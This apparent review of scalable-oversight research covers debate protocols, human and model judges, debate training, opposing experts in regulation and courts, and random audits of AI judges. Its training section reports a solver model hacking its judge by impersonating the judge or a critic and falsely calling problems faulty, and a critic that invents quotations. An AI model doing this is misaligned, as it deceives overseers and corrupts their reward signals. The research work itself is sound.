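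Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same idea in a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob may either dispute one of them or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if that objection is right. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her, when fewer than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single bad paper could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, without checking any.

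If each paper's correctness depended on a similar vote among 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, there would be almost a million claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of following false claims all the way down would still be at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch Alice with 95% probability. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from requesting verdicts.

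These results make obfuscation a smaller problem for arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. They help less with a safety case that depends on a model lacking each of a dozen dangerous abilities, since a mistake about any one of them makes the case false.

### Early experiments and the hidden text

In the first experiments with language, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage they had little time to read. Michael and colleagues (2023) then gave human debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where the lone consultant often obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with language models as debaters, and found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

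Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less able to solve it than the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

One likely explanation is that the debaters in the earlier studies were mostly supplying evidence. If a judge cannot read a book, two opponents who quote from it are very useful. Such a debate makes up for missing information, which is the easiest of the three gaps to close by other means, such as giving the judge the book. A stronger test would let the judge see everything the debaters can see.

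The design of the comparison with consultancy also favored debate. Researchers often told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, and in those cases the judge heard no one argue against it. Real models may be wrong less than half the time, and may not argue for an answer they think is false.

### When a critic helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided both problems. The judges saw the full task and the proposed answer. One strong model solved the problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree, and neither side had to argue for something it judged false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers.

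Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41%.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points | How often the judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
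|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, but the last two changes were not. The first gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler set. That figure is the low end of the 7 to 16 point range for the pairings where debate helped.

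Debate worked when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less after hearing from the critic, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony. The experiment covered only five pairings, and because both conditions failed together, it cannot show which matters more.

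Every strong model in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in the failed pairings, so this advantage was not enough for a pairing to succeed. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. So the judges had learned to use a good critic, but they did not score much higher than it did.

Debate helped mainly by leading judges to reject wrong answers. In the successful pairings, it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones. This matters for training, where each wrong approval rewards a fault. On the programming tasks, judges still did worse with a second consultant than with a critic.

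Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. A developer who wants a label for one answer could therefore ask for only one independent critique.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with 507 people recruited online. Participants saw two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, one true and one false, and picked one. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only explored the idea. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most a hundred words, and chose again. About half of them started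 with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. In a separate consultancy group, where one model argued for either the true or the false statement and answered questions, judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The difference looks larger than it is because the groups started at different levels of accuracy. With two options, people who started at 41% would also have risen to about 50% by tossing a coin the second time. The part of the gain that guessing could not explain is under eight points. A judge who is right 58% of the time on such questions has improved but is still a poor judge.

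Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. In a larger pool of participants, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without the debates, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

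In panels of identical models, outnumbered members were also more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. When Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them deliberate in threes, outnumbered members abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This fits the earlier worry that copies of one model are poor checks on each other.

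Human judges have their own weaknesses that a debater can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) showed people debates in which one side's case contained a cognitive bias. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the debate, 119 sided with the biased debater. Only two of the eight who did look for inconsistencies sided with that debater, which is encouraging, but the group is very small. Few judges mentioned a bias when they explained their verdicts, and those who did were fooled about as often as the rest. Checking an argument for inconsistencies may therefore help judges more than knowing about biases.

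### Debate as a way of training models

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors and biases. It is most dangerous in training, where a model gets many thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever works. All the experiments so far gave debaters a single chance to argue. They measured whether debate improves a verdict, not whether repeated debates also improve the debaters, as Irving and colleagues had hoped they would.

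Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human rater. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the ordinary condition, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of votes in favour became the solver's reward. In the debate condition, the judge first read a critique by the same model that wrote the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

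Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% through training, about nine in ten of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem was faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

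With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the true answers for much longer. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between an exploitable judge and a perfect one.

The two-point gain is modest, but Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted. A developer training a model on work that nobody can grade can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can easily train past it. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is therefore more useful than one that reaches the same accuracy only briefly.

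But the critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what debate training produces by default. They fixed it by penalising critiques above a word limit, and tested limits of up to 150 words. Even at 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. A short limit also leaves less room to explain subtle errors, which are presumably the ones a weak judge most needs explained.

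Instructions made little difference to any of this. The researchers told some critics to be impartial and confirm correct solutions, and told others to attack as hard as possible. Both ended up nitpicking, since they earned reward only when the solver lost. The same incentive to win could also help the overseer. A solver instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. That was a mild test, since a model with a hidden aim acquired in training might be harder to correct than one with a bad instruction.

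Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than fifty words, without reasoning first. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solver's work or claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found. Extra rounds seem worthwhile only when the judge cannot work much out for itself.

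In a last experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers. It became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but training it to convince the judge of the difference was slow. This suggests that a strong critic is of limited use when the judge responds too little or too erratically to correct arguments.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. Accuracy also rose, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too easy for the starting model, which left less to learn from honest criticism. So far, the evidence that debate reduces reward hacking comes from one laboratory and from mathematics, where answers are indisputably right or wrong. On a question of taste or policy, a judge would have less to check the arguments against.

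### Asking the experts to agree

Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a procedure borrowed from mediation. The researchers collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a very hard multiple-choice question and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In the procedure based on mediation, the models looked together for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could change its answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

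Judges working alone were right 19.6% of the time. With debate, they were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would get by picking one of the two experts at random. Reading two separate opinions raised their accuracy to 57.0%, and joint resolution raised it to 62.1%. In a comparison using one pair of experts, joint resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones, who could apparently learn something from the argument.

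It is doubtful whether this counts as oversight. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 cases out of 607, so the accuracy was really that of the experts. Someone who knew which expert in each pair was better, and always believed it, would have been right 64.6% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and say that both procedures are vulnerable if the experts are dishonest. Honest experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Joint resolution is therefore most useful against ordinary mistakes, when the overseer has good reason to trust the parties' motives. It would be poorly suited to supervising two models that might be colluding, or two developers that both wanted a rule relaxed.

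### What this means for an official

The judges in these experiments were language models or members of the public, not regulators, and the researchers knew the right answers. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough to release has no known answer to check against, and may not learn for months or years whether the decision was right. The official also has advantages that the judges in the experiments lacked, including weeks to think, colleagues with technical training, and the power to demand a document when the two sides disagree about what it says.

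The study by Carro and colleagues is the closest to her position because it tested people on technical subjects outside their expertise. It suggests that a short debate between well-informed opponents can move such people towards the truth when a single advocate does not. It doesn't show that they become reliable judges, and it doesn't include the pressures on a real agency, such as a minister who wants the launch to go ahead.

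Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are probably the most useful idea here for an agency. Before paying for a critic of a developer's safety case, it could ask whether the critic is better than its own staff at spotting bad test results, and whether the staff will check what the critic says. It could find out by giving the critic and the staff old cases with known outcomes. An agency might also limit the length of each side's submission, given how much the DeepMind critic gained from verbosity, although none of these studies tested that on people.

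The training results carry over to regulation much less well, because a regulator cannot rerun and retrain a company. A company may prepare its next safety case more carefully if it expects a capable opponent, but it can also spend the time between reviews learning what impresses the officials. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that debaters can choose which true facts a judge hears and how to frame them, which leaves a company some room to use what it has learned even when the officials rule correctly.

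In most of these experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model, or close equals, and saw the same material. This even match may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI regulation, because a developer's critics usually have fewer engineers and less money than the developer, and no access to its files.

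## Do opposing experts help regulators and courts?

Courts were hearing opposing experts long before anyone had two language models debate. Each side in a trial hires someone who knows more than the judge, and the judge has to decide between them. Governments also rely on advocates. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out in *Sequential Advocacy* that a minister of industry is expected to speak for industry, but not for the environment. Economists have worked out several conditions under which hearing opposing advocates should help a badly informed decision maker. Much depends on whether she can check the experts' evidence, who pays for it, and whether she knows what each expert wants.

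### Evidence that the judge can check

Opposing experts help most when they can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a regulator reviews a hundred AI models, ten of which have a serious flaw. Approving a sound model gains the public 10 points, approving a flawed one loses 60, and refusing a model gains nothing. An official who can't tell them apart should approve them all, for a total of 300 points (900 gained, 600 lost). Each developer has a private test that would catch eight of the ten flaws, but doesn't disclose failures.

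If a rival company wants every model refused, it can run the same test and show the official each failure. She then refuses those eight models and approves the rest, including two flawed ones that the test missed, for a total of 780. The rival is as biased as the developers, but it wants to reveal the failures they want to hide. If it could not prove its claims, it would call every model flawed, and she would have to ignore it.

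The official could also do without the rival if she knew about the test. She could ask each developer for its result and treat silence as a failed test, so every developer that passed would be quick to show it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker reasons in this way and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competing parties and a good deal of scepticism.

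An official overseeing AI rarely knows every test that a developer might have run, so she has good reason to want to hear from the developer's opponent too. But the opponent must have the evidence. If a rival cannot run the test on the developer's model, the official gets 300 points.

### Paying someone to look

Someone also has to find the evidence, which takes time and money. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why paying two partisans to do this may be better than paying one neutral investigator. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision maker can move policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. She can't verify how hard anyone searched or write a contract that depends on the quality of the evidence. She can only tie pay to her eventual decision.

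In a simple example, an agency might tighten or relax a safety rule. Searching for evidence for either change takes 1 unit of effort and has a 50% chance of success. An investigator who does both searches has a 50% chance of finding evidence for exactly one change, which would lead the agency to make it. If he does only one search, his chance of changing the rule is also 50%. A bonus for changing the rule therefore gives him no reason to do the second search, and he could earn a bonus for keeping the rule without searching at all.

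Hiring two advocates solves the problem. The agency promises one of them 4 units if it tightens the rule, and the other 4 units if it relaxes it. Each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so her expected payment is 1 unit, just enough to cover the cost of her search. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. The agency therefore gets both searches done at cost, provided that the advocates can't forge evidence.

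Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time and one finds strong evidence early, the other can hope only for a draw and stops looking unless a draw is also rewarded. But an advocate who is paid for a draw will sometimes collect the money without having worked. Beniers and colleagues suggest having the advocates search one after the other, as most European governments do with their budgets. The spending ministries first argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. A regulator could similarly wait for a developer to file a safety case, then pay a critic for defeating it. This reduces unearned payments, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

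### When nobody can check what the expert says

An official cannot check some of an expert's claims before she must decide, such as a forecast of how quickly criminals will learn to misuse a model. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, one statement from each cannot reveal the whole truth, though allowing rebuttals can.

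That last result seems to conflict with the experiments on model debaters, in which rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. This is probably because Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts and the decision maker reason perfectly about each other's motives, whereas language models and tired officials do not.

In these models the experts disagree about a single quantity, such as how strict a rule should be. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) showed that when a decision has two or more parts, full honesty is generally possible however biased the experts are. Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which the House of Representatives debated in 1977. The car industry talked almost entirely about jobs and environmentalists about health. Both were strongly biased, but together they told Congress a good deal.

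Suppose an official has to decide how many weeks to test a model and how to divide that time between cyberattacks and biological weapons. The right answer is eight weeks, with 60% of the time on cyberattacks. The developer wants only four weeks but doesn't care how they are divided. A group that campaigns about engineered diseases also favors eight weeks but wants a larger share spent on biological weapons. The official can ask the group about the length and the developer about the division, because neither has a reason to mislead her on the question she asks it.

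Few experts have interests as tidy as these, but Battaglini's method still works when their interests are mixed. The official can ask each expert about a combination of issues on which he has nothing to gain by lying. To do this, she has to know what each expert wants, and both experts must know the facts. The experts must also want to move the decision in different directions, but not exactly opposite ones, because the dispute would then be about a single quantity again. An agency may therefore learn more from several critics with different worries than from one who opposes the developer on everything.

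*Regulation with Interested Experts* (Johnston 2012), an unfinished draft, applies this kind of reasoning to regulators. The experts in its model want more regulation, or less, whatever the facts, but they lose something by lying. A regulator always does better with two experts whose preferences conflict than with one, though she may have to pay at least one of them for giving advice against its own interest. Johnston also finds that an expert becomes more honest when the regulator's own check on the facts is less accurate, because she relies more on the expert's report, so the report has to be more reliable to persuade her. This would help weak overseers if real experts behaved this way, but the regulator's check must still carry some information, and she must refuse to act unless it agrees with the expert.

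### Rewards that depend on a rival

An overseer may not know what the experts want, and she may care about what they do as well as what they say. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers this problem for AI agents. Two agents each choose a number, and a human wants both to choose the true value, θ. Agent 1 prefers θ + b₁ and agent 2 prefers θ + b₂. The human knows neither θ nor the biases b₁ and b₂.

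Suppose θ is 10, and the biases are −3 and +3. Left alone, the agents choose 7 and 13. A penalty for disagreeing would bring them closer together, but they might settle on the same wrong number. Bergemann and colleagues instead design rewards that depend on the difference between the two choices, and that use this difference to work out the biases. In equilibrium the agents choose

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁)

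where η is a small number that the human sets. If η is 0.1, the agents choose 9.7 and 10.3. They are still 0.6 apart, and dividing that by η gives 6, the difference between their biases. From this the rewards infer each agent's bias and cancel it. The human's loss, measured by the sum of the squared errors, falls from 18 to 0.18, and a smaller η would reduce it further.

The last step of the inference depends on a strong assumption, because a difference of 6 could come from biases of −3 and +3, −1 and +5, or countless other pairs. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the biases lie on a known curve that slopes downwards through zero. Each possible value of b₁ then goes with exactly one value of b₂, and the agents lean in opposite directions. In the example, the human knows in advance that the biases are equal and opposite. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie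 on any curve, in which case the rewards can no longer achieve the ideal result. They leave the best design for that case as an open problem.

In these equations, the rewards can also fail to correct the agents' biases if the human is wrong about the curve. Suppose she expects equal and opposite biases, but both agents have a bias of +3 and choose 13. The difference between their choices is zero, so the rewards correct nothing, and the agreement might even reassure her. Small errors can also mislead her. When η is 0.1, an accidental difference of 0.2 between the choices looks like a difference of 2 between the biases.

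This scheme suits AI models better than companies, because a regulator using it on companies would need large fines and subsidies that changed with tiny differences in conduct. Nobody has yet shown that it works on real models, and a real model's biases probably can't be reduced to a single number.

### Experts lean towards the side that hires them

Most of these theories assume that an expert's bias exists before she is hired. The exception is Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which the agency makes its advocates partisan through how it pays them. Simply being hired by one side can also bias an expert. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders' risk. The experts attended a two-day workshop on the tests they would use, then returned weeks later to meet a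 real lawyer for what they believed was ordinary paid work. They all received the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution-side score would be higher than about 80% of defence-side scores. Not every expert was biased, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in his field try to be objective.

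The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies more on the assessor's judgement, than on a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending. A critic of a safety case will probably also show more bias when judging whether the testers tried hard enough than when checking whether a script produces the stated result.

Who hires an expert can also affect which evidence the expert emphasises. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for an opinion. The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But participants working for the defence were more likely than those working for the alleged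 victim's lawyer to pick out evidence against the allegation. The difference was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 and barely reached statistical significance.

Half the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis, in which they listed the evidence in a table and marked how well each item fitted three rival explanations. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they chose. A regulator probably can't remove this bias by giving a hired critic a more structured way to assess the evidence.

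Some of the bias comes from which experts accept the work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About two thirds would take a death penalty case from either side or from the court, and a fifth would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work only for the prosecution. That 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone.

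*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, by Robertson and Yokum, describes one proposed remedy for expert bias, in which an intermediary picks an expert and pays her to review the case without telling her which side asked. Their experiment, with 275 mock jurors, tested whether such experts are more persuasive, not whether they are more accurate. An AI regulator could similarly send test results to a specialist through an intermediary. This would not help if the specialist already had firm views about AI companies.

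### Do opposing experts improve the decision?

Biased experts might still help a judge if each exposes the other's mistakes. In an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, *Nothing But the Truth?* found that competition made experts truthful enough for mock jurors to improve their decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise. Their later experiments, reported in *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), found that competing testimony alone did not lead unsophisticated people to decide as sophisticated people do. Opposing experts can therefore improve a weak judge's decisions without making them as good as a strong judge's, much as Carro and colleagues found with debating models.

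Research on scientific evidence in court is less encouraging. *Expert Evidence*, an overview on psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, reports that experts find the flaws in a weak study when asked to testify against it. However, their testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of all expert evidence, and no better at telling good methods from bad. Cross-examination didn't help jurors notice flaws either. A more recent article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Making Science Clear in Court*, says that opposing experts and cross-examination both help only some of the time.

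This general scepticism could be dangerous in AI regulation. A company with a weak safety case need only persuade officials that the experts disagree. It would benefit from an opponent who made every safety claim look equally doubtful, particularly where the law lets the company release its model unless the regulator can prove a risk.

In adversarial procedure the parties decide what evidence to present, whereas in inquisitorial procedure, which many legal systems use, the judge runs the investigation. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the inquisitor's neutrality. In their model, an adversarial judge works from the most favourable evidence each party can find, while an inquisitor averages a sample. Neither procedure is always better. If a safeguard works in nineteen tests and fails in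 one, the adversarial judge may hear about one success and one failure. That is enough if the safeguard must never fail, but it gives a poor idea of how often the safeguard works.

Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, ran experiments over several years to measure how often hidden facts came out under each procedure and how accurate the decisions were. Inquisitorial procedure did better when the information was private, and adversarial procedure did better when it was correlated, meaning that what one side knew was related to what the other knew.

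This is probably the most useful finding for AI regulation, although the participants were playing an economic game, not examining software. A developer's failed tests, training records and internal warnings are mostly private. An outside critic can't ask about a test it has no reason to think exists, so an official with the power to demand files may learn more than one who listens to opposing experts. Once a model is on sale and outsiders can test it, they know more of what the developer knows, and an opposing expert becomes more useful.

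Courts have also tried to make opposing experts less combative. Australian judges, and more recently English ones, sometimes have them testify together. The experts meet beforehand and list their disagreements, then answer the judge's questions and challenge each other. This resembles the joint procedure that helped the weakest judges of language models. Most of the evidence for joint testimony is the opinions of judges and lawyers, who tend to like it. They can say whether it saved time or clarified the dispute, but they seldom learn which expert was right.

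Regulators often use advisory committees for a similar purpose. At the US Food and Drug Administration, outside specialists may hear from both a drug's manufacturer and the agency's reviewers before they vote, and the agency can overrule their vote. Researchers can compare members' votes with their financial ties, but a link doesn't show whether the money changed members' views or went to people who already agreed with the company. Unlike AI regulators, the committees can also draw on the agency reviewers' examination of detailed trial data that the manufacturer had to submit.

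### Who could oppose an AI developer?

Rival developers have the engineers, the computing power and a commercial motive to find faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but were also less useful.

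The exchange showed that rivals can find real faults in each other's models. It did not test adversarial oversight, because participation was voluntary and no regulator was judging. The models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the result. Both companies also knew they were about to publish reviews of each other's models, which may have encouraged them to be polite.

For a tougher test, a regulator could ask a rival developer to try to break a particular safeguard before launch. It should accept only failures that its own staff can reproduce, since a rival gains from exaggeration as well as from honest criticism. It would also have to protect trade secrets, probably by letting the rival query the model without seeing its weights or training records. It should ask rivals about each other's products rather than about the rules. Both would like lighter rules, and Krishna and Morgan's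 result suggests that hearing from a second developer with the same bias would add nothing.

Academics have less to gain from blocking a launch, and many would accept a modest fee and the chance to publish. But they often need a developer's permission to study its newest models, and some rely on the developer for computing credits, research grants or jobs for their students. Those who refuse all such ties may be the ones who already distrust the industry, as in Neal's survey. To get a balanced view, a regulator would have to look at who declined to take part as well as who volunteered.

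Campaign groups are more clearly opposed to the developers, and even those with few technical staff can tell an official which harms to ask about. A children's charity may know a great deal about how adults approach children online, even if it knows nothing about how a model works. Under Battaglini's theory, such groups could help the official because their concerns differ from the developer's without being the exact opposite.

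The EU's scientific panel is more like an inquisitor's assistant than an opponent. Its alerts can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model, and the AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers. Given what Block and colleagues found about private information, an evaluation by the office may suit unreleased models better than a public contest would. But the panel isn't rewarded for winning, so it may lack the motive to search that Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have. The office could create that motive by appointing one expert to look for reasons to restrict a model and another to look for reasons not to, and giving both the same access.

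All of these arrangements become much weaker if everyone qualified to criticise a frontier developer depends on the same few companies. The experts may then share a bias, and an official who hears them agree could easily mistake it for confirmation. Paying for a second opinion would not help, because the second expert would share the bias. Hiding the client's name would not help either if every expert hopes to work for one of those companies later.

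An agency could recruit some of its critics from fields where careers do not depend on AI companies. A statistician from a drug regulator can tell whether a developer ran enough trials, and a bank's security engineer can try to break into a system that runs the model. Neither would know as much about the model as its makers, but they could find some flaws and demonstrate them to the official, provided the law gave them access without the developer's permission.

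## Can checking a random sample replace checking everything?

A tax office examines only a small share of returns closely, but few people can be sure that theirs won't be among them. Audit by sampling uses the same idea. An overseer who has too little time to check all the conduct closely checks a random sample of it instead. The fifty code reviewers who had one minute for each of 90,000 changes could spend an hour on each of 1,500 and leave the rest unchecked.

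Random audits can deter a company from breaking a rule, because the company can work out that the risk of an audit isn't worth taking. A model in training doesn't necessarily make this calculation, but its developer can use a small number of careful checks to correct the scores that a judge that is cheap to run gives to all the model's answers.

### When a small risk of an audit is enough

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker argued that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply his reasoning to AI. In its simplest form, a company obeys a rule if

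p × d × F > g

where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit recognises the violation, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer would save $10 million by skipping a set of safety tests, and the fine is $200 million. If an audit has a 50% chance of recognising the violation, the regulator has to audit more than 10% of such decisions to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. If auditors would recognise only one violation in 25, the expected fine is $8 million even when they audit everything, so the developer still gains an average of $2 million by skipping the tests.

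A larger fine can make up for weak auditors, but only up to a point. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. If launching a model early is worth €100 million to that developer, the chance of being checked and caught has to exceed one in six for the fine to deter it. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot fine anyone, so its findings deter companies mainly by threatening their reputations.

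Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because a company that might have to pay the fine anyway gains less by obeying. Agarwal and colleagues show that deterrence depends on the gap between the auditor's chance of condemning a guilty party and its chance of condemning an innocent one. If audits condemn 50% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, d is effectively 20%. The regulator in the example would then have to audit more than 25% of decisions.

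Random checks also depend on the inspector's incentives. Suppose an audit takes an inspector 1 unit of effort and catching a violation earns her a reward worth 10. She will audit only if at least 10% of the conduct breaks the rules. If a heavy fine pushes violations below that level, she audits less, and breaking the rules becomes attractive again. In equilibrium, doubling the fine halves the number of audits and leaves violations at 10%. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance, regardless of what inspectors find.

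Agarwal and colleagues treated training rewards as the incentives and kept adjusting them for two language models, one that solved programming problems and one that decided when to challenge the first model's answers. This reduced hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers, by up to 52%.

### Correcting a cheap judge

Suppose a cheap model judge marks 100,000 answers and approves 90% of them. Careful reviewers then take another 500 answers at random from the same source, and find that the judge approves 15 percentage points more than it should. The corrected estimate is that 75% of the answers are good. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule:

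corrected estimate = judge's average − judge's average error in the careful sample

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the reviewers are right, but a bad judge makes it less precise. If the judge approves every good answer and 60% of the bad ones, the margin of error is about 3.1 points either way. The reviewers' 500 verdicts alone would give a margin of 3.8 points, so the judge adds little. A judge that approved only 20% of the bad answers would reduce the margin to 1.9 points.

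Training needs a correction for each answer, not just for the average. One method divides each correction by the chance that the answer would be checked. If a cheating answer earns one point too many and the developer checks one answer in ten, the developer deducts ten points from each cheating answer it finds. This averages out to one point per cheating answer, including those it misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that such corrections are right on average if every answer the cheap judge accepted has some chance of being checked and the checks have no systematic errors.

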